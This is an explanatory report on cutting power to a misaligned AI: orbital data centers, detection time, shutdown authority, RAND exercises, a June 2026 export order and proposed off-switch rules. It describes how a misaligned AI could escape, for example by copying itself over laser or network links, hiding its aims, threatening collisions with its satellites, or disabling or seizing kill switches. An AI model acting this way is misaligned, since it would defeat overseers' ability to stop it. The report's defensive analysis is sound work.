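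The defenders would also lose their advantage if officials blacked out every large site. Officials would do better to cut power only where they suspected the misaligned AI was running and keep trusted AI running elsewhere. That plan would fail if the trusted systems were copies of the same misaligned model or shared its aims.

### When would a low-power AI be dangerous anyway?

A low-power AI could be a serious danger despite the defenders' advantage if all of these conditions held:

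1. **It is good enough at something harmful.** Some harms require a fixed level of skill, however capable the defenders are. Helping someone make a dangerous virus is the usual example. An AI that had to outthink much larger systems for years would be in a far weaker position.
2. **It can act outside its own machine.** It needs a network connection or a person willing to carry out its instructions, and probably money.
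3. **It can work slowly or finish quickly.** A slow AI can succeed if nobody is looking for it. Otherwise it has to act before defenders close the gap, as in the Firefox test, where the fixes already existed but users didn't have them yet.
4. **People can't easily undo the harm.** Defenders can repair a hacked website in a day, but they can't recall a virus that is spreading from person to person.

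Cutting the power would do little about any of these unless people already knew which building to go to. To guard against a small AI, they would need to protect the files of dangerous models from theft, install security fixes faster, and check who is ordering the materials for biological weapons. A small AI would still depend on human industry for replacement chips and batteries, but with a few spares it might not need any for years.

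## Would data centers in orbit be out of reach?

Some companies want to avoid the wait for power on the ground by putting AI chips on satellites. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) reports that a new AI data center in some places can wait 5 to 15 years for electricity. A satellite generates its own electricity, and people can't physically reach it to open a breaker.

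### How it would work

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's design for data centers in orbit. The satellites would follow the line between day and night around the Earth, so their solar panels would be in sunlight almost all the time. A panel in that orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at a middle latitude.

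A vacuum carries no heat away from the chips, even though space is cold. Pipes have to move the heat to radiators, which are flat panels that give it off as infrared light.

The satellites would exchange data by laser. Lasers can carry more data over shorter distances, so Google's example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. The satellites would communicate with the ground by radio at first and by laser later.

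SpaceX would connect its computing satellites by laser to Starlink, its existing internet satellites, which would pass the data to ground stations. In the sample layout it gave regulators, about half of the computing satellites would regularly pass through the Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries or have to pause computing.

### What is in orbit now?

The AI hardware known to be in orbit uses kilowatts of power, while the largest data centers on the ground use about a million.

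The startup Starcloud launched the first NVIDIA H100 into space in November 2025. Its satellite, Starcloud-1, weighs 60 kg, and Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* compares it to a dorm-room refrigerator. The satellite's one GPU draws at most 0.7 kW. It has run a small Google language model and trained a tiny one, but its 80 gigabytes of memory are only about a seventh of what Amazon's Ergo needs. A larger satellite with several GPUs was due to follow in October 2026, according to Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite*.

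China started earlier. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites, the first of a planned 2,800 in their Three-Body Computing Constellation. Together the 12 have roughly the computing power of two or three H100s.

The larger projects are still plans. Google has signed a contract to launch Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). On December 1, NVIDIA announced that it had worked with SpaceX to design a version of its newest computing platform for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

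On November 25, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use by US satellites, approved SpaceX's request for up to one million computing satellites, called Starmind. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites of all kinds in orbit (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space*, 2026). Each Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

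The approval doesn't show that the satellites are close to launch. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX has to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040. Smith also cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American.

### Radiators, panels and rockets

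A surface gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. For a flat radiator that radiates from both sides,

heat per square meter = 2 × *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and *ε*, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect one. At 300 K, or 27°C, with an emissivity of 0.9, this gives

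2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = about 830 watts.

A 1 GW data center would therefore need about 1.2 square kilometers (300 acres) of radiator. The radiator would also absorb heat from the Earth. If it absorbed 100 watts per square meter, the area would rise to about 1.4 square kilometers. Running the radiator at 330 K would shrink it by almost a third, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

The solar panels would be bigger. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume cells that are 22 percent efficient and cover 90 percent of the panel, so a square meter produces about 270 watts and 1 GW needs 3.7 square kilometers. Starcloud has proposed a 5 GW station with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometers on each side, or about 3.2 square kilometers per gigawatt, which would require slightly better panels.

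None of this breaks the laws of physics, but it is far beyond what anyone has built. The main cooling system on the International Space Station can shed about 70 kW of heat. In an interview republished by ISS Tracker as *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, Starcloud says that making a very large, light and cheap radiator is one of its two main engineering tasks.

The heavier an orbital data center is, the more it costs to launch. Published figures range from 10 to 100 kilograms per kilowatt. The lowest comes from SpaceX's projection that a million metric tons of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing, as reported by the data center company Introl. The highest comes from Gravitas, a 2-ton satellite that the startup K2 Space built to generate 20 kW, according to daily.dev. The table uses two launch prices from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues: $3,600 per kilogram, roughly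 the current price, and $200, which they think is possible by the mid-2030s.

| Satellite | Mass per kW | Mass for 1 GW | Launch cost at $3,600 per kg | Launch cost at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's projection | 10 kg | 10,000 metric tons | $36 billion | $2 billion |
| Starcloud-3, a 200 kW design | 15 kg | 15,000 metric tons | $54 billion | $3 billion |
| Starlink v2 mini, in orbit | 21 kg | 20,500 metric tons | $74 billion | $4.1 billion |
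| Gravitas | 100 kg | 100,000 metric tons | $360 billion | $20 billion |

The Starlink row is probably the best guide because thousands of these satellites exist, but they don't carry AI chips or the large radiators that such chips need. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by building the solar panel, chips and radiator as a single unit.

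Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare launch costs with electricity bills. At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-type satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, spread over five years. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, and the researchers say it isn't a full economic analysis.

Starcloud expects data centers in orbit to become cheaper than those on the ground within five years. Amazon told the FCC that SpaceX's plan was speculative, according to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, also disputed the plan, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. Starcloud is raising money and Amazon competes with SpaceX in satellites, so neither is neutral.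 But SpaceX itself warned investors about the technical complexity of orbital data centers, according to Wondrasek's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026).

A shortage of rockets may limit orbital data centers more than the price of launches. If 1 GW of inference earns $100 billion a year, even a $74 billion launch bill would be less than one year's revenue. But SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries about 17 metric tons of satellites at a time, so launching 20,500 tons would take around 1,200 flights, or more than seven years at the 2025 rate. Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, would need about 100 flights if it reached the 200-ton capacity that Google's researchers assume.

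A dangerous AI might need far less than a gigawatt. The Starcloud-3 satellite's 200 kW would power one of Microsoft's newest racks, enough to run thousands of agents. By the same formulas, the satellite would need 740 square meters of solar panels and a radiator about the size of a tennis court. A few such satellites could weaken the power grid as a check on AI long before orbital data centers replaced those on the ground.

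### What would the satellites still need from people?

Starcloud has advertised computing that is "fully independent of Earth". An orbital data center does avoid the utility, the gas pipeline, the air permit and the local planning board. It also needs no cooling water. But it still needs:

- **Rockets.** Every satellite and every replacement has to get a launch. Starcloud may struggle to book any after SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*.
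- **A connection to the ground.** The AI can't affect anything on Earth without ground stations or someone else's communications satellites. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a separate fleet of communications satellites to link the computing satellites to users.
- **Radio licenses.** US companies need the FCC's permission for the frequencies that connect satellites with the ground.
- **Operators.** People and software on the ground monitor the satellites, correct faults and retire old ones.

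Repair is the biggest difference between a data center in orbit and one on the ground. Technicians replace failed chips in Google's data centers by hand, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "obviously impracticable in space". Their simplest solution is to launch spare chips along with the working ones.

Radiation may be less of a problem than it sounds. Google's researchers exposed one of the company's AI chips to a proton beam, and its memory first showed irregularities at a dose of 2,000 rad. A shielded chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, so it would take about 13 years to reach that dose. Radiation would also cause occasional wrong answers. The researchers think the rate is probably acceptable for inference but are less sure about training.

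The satellites are planned to last five years. If launches stopped, a fleet with satellites evenly spread in age would lose about a fifth of its original capacity each year. If the satellites weighed as much per watt as Starlink's, keeping 1 GW running would require launching about 4,100 metric tons a year, or about 20 Starship launches.

An AI in orbit could run for years after human workers disappeared, probably longer than it could at most sites on the ground. During that time, its dependence on people for upkeep would give them little protection if it only wanted to keep running. But the AI couldn't do much, because the ground stations and the internet would lose power and a satellite can't build robots or rockets. To outlast its satellites, the AI would need a working space industry on Earth, which in 2026 still requires a great many people.

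### Who could stop them?

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Who could use it | How fast | Harm to other satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command the satellites to switch off their chips | The operator | Minutes over working laser links; possibly hours by radio | None |
| Refuse to carry their data | The company that runs the communications satellites | Minutes | None, if it blocks only these satellites |
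| Close the ground stations | The owner or a government | Hours or more | No damage, but other users may lose service |
| Stop launching replacements | Rocket companies and governments | Years | None |
| Destroy the satellites | A few militaries | Hours for the first; many would take far longer | Debris that can last for decades or centuries |

A command from the operator would be by far the best option. The operator could have the satellites cut power to the AI chips while their flight computers kept them on course, or turn their solar panels away from the sun.

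SpaceX plans to send almost everything by laser and use radio only briefly, as a backup when the lasers fail. A satellite 650 kilometers up circles the Earth in about 98 minutes, so without a relay the operator may have to wait for it to pass over a ground station.

On July 24, 2025, a failure in the software that runs Starlink's core network interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours, showing how much a satellite network can depend on its operator. SpaceX could presumably block its computing satellites without causing such a wide outage.

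One company could own all the controls. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so it could develop the AI, build and launch the satellites, carry their data and own many of the ground stations. If its managers refused to act, outsiders would have no other supplier to ask, which is also the case at xAI's gas plant in Mississippi. Google's satellites will at least depend on another company's rockets.

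The US government could then order the company to act, or take over its control rooms itself. Section 706 of the Communications Act also lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a "state of public peril" or another national emergency. Those conditions fit an AI emergency better than the laws on electricity shortages do. But the section may not cover lasers, and it doesn't apply to ground stations in other countries.

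Closing the ground stations too early could also backfire, because the AI would keep running on sunlight and people could no longer send commands to the satellites. They should send the shutdown command before cutting the links. A timer on each satellite would solve part of this problem. Regulators could require a circuit, one the AI couldn't alter, that turned off the chips after an hour without a valid signal from the ground, so that cutting the links would also stop the AI. Some spacecraft already have a similar timer, which switches them to a backup program if they receive nothing from Earth for long enough.

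Cutting the links would not stop any copies of the model on the ground. Google's researchers put the speed of Starlink's laser links at about 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model could move to another satellite in about 80 seconds.

### Shooting satellites down

The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles. China's 2007 test created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which are still in orbit. Russia's 2021 test created over 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

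A military could easily find the targets, since satellites this large are easy to track and in July 2026 the FCC (2026) required operators to share tracking data. But the records might not show which satellites were running a particular model, and no country has nearly enough missiles to destroy a fleet of 100,000.

The debris would be worse in a crowded orbit. SpaceX's sample layout has rings of 11,539 satellites between 967 and 1,002 kilometers up. A circle at that height is about 46,200 kilometers around, so the satellites would be only

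46,200 km ÷ 11,539 = 4 km apart.

Fragments from one destroyed satellite would spread around the ring and into other orbits. At that height, they could stay up for centuries.

SpaceX tells the FCC that its fleet would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, and that it has only one dead satellite in orbit. The Center for Space Environmentalism calls the first claim a "volume" fallacy and says SpaceX ignores risks that build up over generations. The center has the better argument, because satellites and debris move at several kilometers a second and sweep through a lot of space. SpaceX's good safety record also comes from satellites that obey their operator, and a fleet controlled by a misaligned AI might not obey.

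Such an AI could use thrusters to steer the satellites into others, threatening satellite services such as weather forecasting and navigation. A military might then hesitate to attack, even if it was willing to accept the debris from its own missiles. The threat would be weaker if the thrusters had a separate control system that the AI couldn't reach.

Governments would also have to deal with satellites that belong to other countries. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The United States could ask China to switch off a Chinese computing satellite, but shooting it down could start a war.

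## Would people use the switch in time, and can it be kept?

Every way of cutting an AI's power depends on people deciding to use it in time, which would require them to do five things. Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off, and these properties interfere with four of the five.

| What people have to do | What could stop them | Sourbut's term |
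|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | The AI hides its aims or the power it has gained | Imperceptibility |
| Find the hardware | Copies run at many sites, and others can take over | Robustness, expansionism |
| Have the authority to act | Emergency laws mostly deal with electricity shortages and attacks on the grid | None |
| Agree to act | Companies, customers and governments would lose something they rely on | Dependence |
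| Finish before the AI has other options | The AI gains power quickly, spreads or fights back | Rapidity, expansionism, defence |

A cutoff works only if

time to notice + time to find + time to decide + time to cut < time the AI needs to escape.

Cutting the power can be the quickest part of the response, but even that may take too long. A data center next to a Texas wind farm has 30 minutes to disconnect, while a one-terabyte model could be copied out over a fast connection in about 13 minutes. People therefore have to gain most of their time by noticing the problem sooner. Sourbut compares this to dealing with meteorites, where early detection makes up for slow reactions.

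Late detection is especially dangerous if the AI is copying itself. If it started as one copy and doubled every day, there would be 128 copies after a week, which people might easily overlook. After 30 days there would be over a billion, if it could find enough computers.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical response as detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and then intervening. They point out that these steps don't always have to happen one at a time. An automatic limit could pause a model at the first warning sign, before anyone knows what is wrong. This saves time but produces more false alarms.

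Some of Sourbut's properties are also good for business, because customers want a service that survives a power failure and companies want customers to depend on it. Sourbut expects the first serious resistance to unplugging AI to come from dependence, including emotional attachment to AI systems and concern for their welfare.

### Would people agree to a shutdown?

MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required* argues that people would not use the switch in time, because they will soon be unable to give up the AI systems they have handed work to. In its example, a hospital saves 100 lives a week, then 200 after it starts using AI. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to its recent rate, but it would look like killing 100 patients a week.

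According to the essay, experts will also disagree about when AI becomes dangerous. Some will always be able to argue that one more step is safe and point to its benefits, so a shutdown would seem premature until it was too late.

The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting off all the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives. Instead, President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

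A tribute is a poor reason to risk lives, so the example is weak evidence of what people would do in an emergency. The essay accepts that a real threat would be a stronger motive, but argues that people will act together only if they believe in the threat. An expensive shutdown would give many of them a reason not to believe in it.

The example also involves cutting power to everyone, while a deliberate cutoff could be much smaller. At its peak, the New Carlisle data center needs about 1.2 GW, or 0.25% of average US electricity use. If a gigawatt of AI earns $100 billion a year, shutting down the site for three days would cost its users almost $1 billion in revenue. The US economy produces more than $80 billion of goods and services a day. A national blackout that stopped half of that for three days would cost $120 billion, about 120 times as much, and kill many people.

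*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) supports the technical side of this reply. The MIRI researchers call shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" if they are contained in data centers, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread to large numbers of personal computers.

A small cutoff also requires fewer people to agree. In Sichuan, one government notice was enough to cut off 26 bitcoin mining companies. In the United Arab Emirates, a fire department cut the power to an Amazon data center without a national debate.

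But the reply works only if officials know which data centers to cut. If they had to shut down every large one, they would also interrupt banks, hospitals and government services that rely on the same buildings. The comparison of costs also counts only the AI company's lost revenue. As more hospitals and businesses depend on AI, a cutoff could harm them much more than it harms the company. A targeted cutoff is therefore a good answer to the Edison example, but a weaker one to the essay's argument about dependence.

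### The June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026, the US government got two of the world's most capable AI models withdrawn within hours, without cutting their power. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

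The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the jailbroken model found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

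Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a license requirement immediately, by letter. Those rules clearly cover exporting a model's file, but it is much less clear that they cover a foreigner using a model that stays on American computers.

About two weeks later, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the order.

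The order shows that a government can act quickly against a leading AI model, even one that its developer says had reached hundreds of millions of people. MIRI's essay had said it was not at all clear what would happen if a president ordered every AI lab to shut down. In this case, one department gave an order and one company obeyed. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which gave many customers an alternative.

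A company can also withdraw a model from an off-grid campus, such as one with its own gas engines, as easily as from one that uses the grid.

However, the order would not necessarily have stopped a misaligned AI. As Anthropic describes it, the order covered access by foreign nationals and did not require the company to turn off any chips or delete the models, so a model could have kept running inside the company. The order also depended on Anthropic's cooperation and on working software controls. It would do little about a model that anyone can download, because developers lose control of a model once they publish the file (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

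Withdrawing a model is a good first step. Cutting the power is most useful if the company refuses to withdraw the model or its software controls fail. Officials could try both at once if they had reason to think the AI was already resisting.

### What happened in RAND's exercises?

The Commerce Department knew which model it was worried about and who owned it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises on a harder situation, held at RAND starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

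The scenario had two parts:

1. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

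In the first part, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI had escaped human control, and they could hardly do both.

The players did identify some actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. This is encouraging for a deliberate cutoff, because officials could start one before settling who was to blame.

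But in all four exercises, the players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the vehicles, robots and control systems under attack. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest ones, and to have a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. They had none, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, in case an attacker took over the software.

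By the second part, some players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one exercise, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to coordinate a response.

The scenario moved ahead by a week whatever the players advised, so the exercises don't show whether officials would act in time. They do show how much harm a slow investigation could allow, since a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry more than 750 copies of a one-terabyte model in a week.

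PJM's registry of large customers would supply part of the missing list. Officials could use it to find the big data centers, but they would still need to know which models were running there and how to shut off the backup power.

### Should a grid connection depend on a working off-switch?

One proposal would use the grid connection to get this information. Before a very large data center received power, its owner would have to tell the authorities:

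- who owns the site and who its main customers are
- whether it will train or run the most capable AI models
- which essential services, such as hospital or banking systems, share the building
- what backup power it has
- who can shut it down, and how.

Grid operators wouldn't have to judge whether an AI was safe. A specialized agency or auditor would check the answers, and the utility would wait for its approval, as utilities often wait for an electrical inspection before they connect a new building. Owners would have to report major changes later, because a new model can make a site much more dangerous even if the building stays the same.

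The proposal would also require people to test the shutdown beforehand. In a realistic test, staff would disconnect the network, open the main breakers, stop the batteries and generators from taking over, and check that nothing restarted by itself. They would time each step and make sure essential services could move elsewhere.

Governments already attach conditions to electricity for data centers, though not for AI safety. The closest precedent is in Québec, where the utility Hydro-Québec bases its terms of service partly on what a customer's computers are doing. It has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kW of equipment. With two hours' notice, it can make them reduce their use to 5 percent of their recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. Customers who say they need the power for something else face different charges if the utility finds them mining within five years.

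The same limit would not stop an AI. A 100 MW data center that cut its power use to 5 percent would still draw 5 MW, enough to run roughly 2,000 to 10,000 copies of today's most capable models. A rule meant to stop an AI would have to require complete disconnection.

Singapore makes developers apply for a share of a limited amount of new data center capacity, at least 200 MW in the current round. The government can therefore compare projects before they are built, and it could add safety to its criteria. Ireland requires new data centers to provide new generating capacity. This helps the grid, but any generators at the site could also keep an AI running after the utility opened its breaker.

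Off-grid power is the biggest weakness of this proposal. Developers that don't apply for a grid connection don't have to meet its conditions, and strict conditions would give more of them a reason to leave the grid. Regulators could attach the same requirements to air permits for gas plants and to reactor licenses, but solar and battery sites need neither. A better rule would apply to any data center above a certain size, whatever its source of power, with the grid connection as just one convenient place to enforce it.

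### MIRI's plans for an off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a broader "Off Switch", meaning all the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt dangerous AI activity worldwide, possibly for decades. The switch would have several levels, so a government could stop one model or one kind of training without stopping everything. A first version might cover only the United States.

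Much of the work would be organizational. Barnett and Scher ask who should have the authority to order a shutdown, what the chain of command would be, and whether officials have more than one independent way to shut off a data center. They consider agreement the hardest part. Governments would have to accept that AI is dangerous enough to justify the switch before an emergency occurred.

Barnett and colleagues focus on controlling AI chips. They think governments could already track new shipments, inspect data centers and restrict what runs there without solving any new technical problems. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use are much further off. For emergencies, they suggest tracing an AI through its internet address and having cloud companies and banks check customers' identities to make it harder for the AI to rent computers.

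Off-grid power weakens these plans less than it weakens conditions on grid access, because an inspector can count chips whether a site runs on the grid, gas or solar panels. Officials could even use chip records to find a single rack beside a small solar farm, a site they would probably not recognize in a satellite image. But the plans would still need a way to shut down private engines and batteries in an emergency. They would also miss a model running slowly on an ordinary server with no AI chips. Barnett and colleagues rate controls on consumer computers as far from ready.

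The Last-minute Wake-up plan assumes that world leaders will do little until AI causes substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then start monitoring computing worldwide. That may be a realistic guess about politics, but the plan works only if people can survive the emergency and stop it. Inspections and shutdown procedures would be much harder to set up during a crisis, which is a good reason to test them beforehand, even if leaders doubt they will need them.

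### What could go wrong with a switch?

A sensitive alarm will often be wrong, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitoring system checks each of 75 large data centers once a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. It will produce about 2.7 false alarms a year. If a real emergency happens once a decade, officials will respond to about 27 false alarms for every real one.

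Shutting down a 1 GW site for a day each time the alarm went off would cost more than $7 billion in lost revenue over the decade. Pausing the suspect model for an hour each time while people investigated would cost about $300 million over the same period. Either amount is small compared with the damage from a takeover. The greater danger may be that officials stop taking the alarm seriously. A short pause makes that less likely because people resent it less, but it helps only if the AI can't use the hour to escape, so officials should cut the site's network connections as soon as the pause begins.

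People could also use a switch for political purposes. A government might shut down a company it disliked or demand customer records to watch its opponents. The June 2026 order raised suspicion of a political motive because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, with no formal test or agreed threshold behind it, and says it is hard to tell whether the motive was safety.

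The order may have had commercial costs too. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a tech industry source said foreign customers would be less willing to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. If so, companies would have a reason to resist even a well-designed official switch.

Clear rules would make the power easier to trust. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June order that followed turned a voluntary testing framework into a licensing system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government still hadn't published the framework in October and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

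Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would reduce abuse, but it could also prevent a necessary one. Suppose each of three officials has a 90 percent chance of being reachable and willing to act in a real emergency. If all three have to agree, the shutdown happens 73 percent of the time. If any two are enough, it happens 97 percent of the time. Suppose each official also has a 10 percent chance of supporting an improper shutdown. If any one official could act alone, an improper shutdown would happen 27 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if two had to agree. These figures assume that the officials decide independently, so they shouldn't all answer to the same person.

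The switch would also be a target. In 2017, hackers used malware called Triton to attack an industrial plant's safety system, which was designed to shut down equipment before it became dangerous. A misaligned AI could similarly disable a remote switch before doing anything suspicious, and regular tests would be the best way to detect this. A manual breaker is much harder to hack, but someone has to reach it and get past anyone guarding it.

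Other countries might also want to use the switch. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which governments slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they worry that this could escalate into war. A hostile government could damage a site directly or fake evidence to make its rival shut the site down. The list that RAND's players wanted would also be useful to a saboteur, so officials would need to protect it while keeping copies ready for the people who might have to use it.

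Barnett and Scher also warn that a misaligned AI could take over the switch and use it on other AI systems. It might shut down the systems people were using to find it and to fix the software flaws it was exploiting. Separate controls at each site would limit the damage, but shutting down every site would then take longer.
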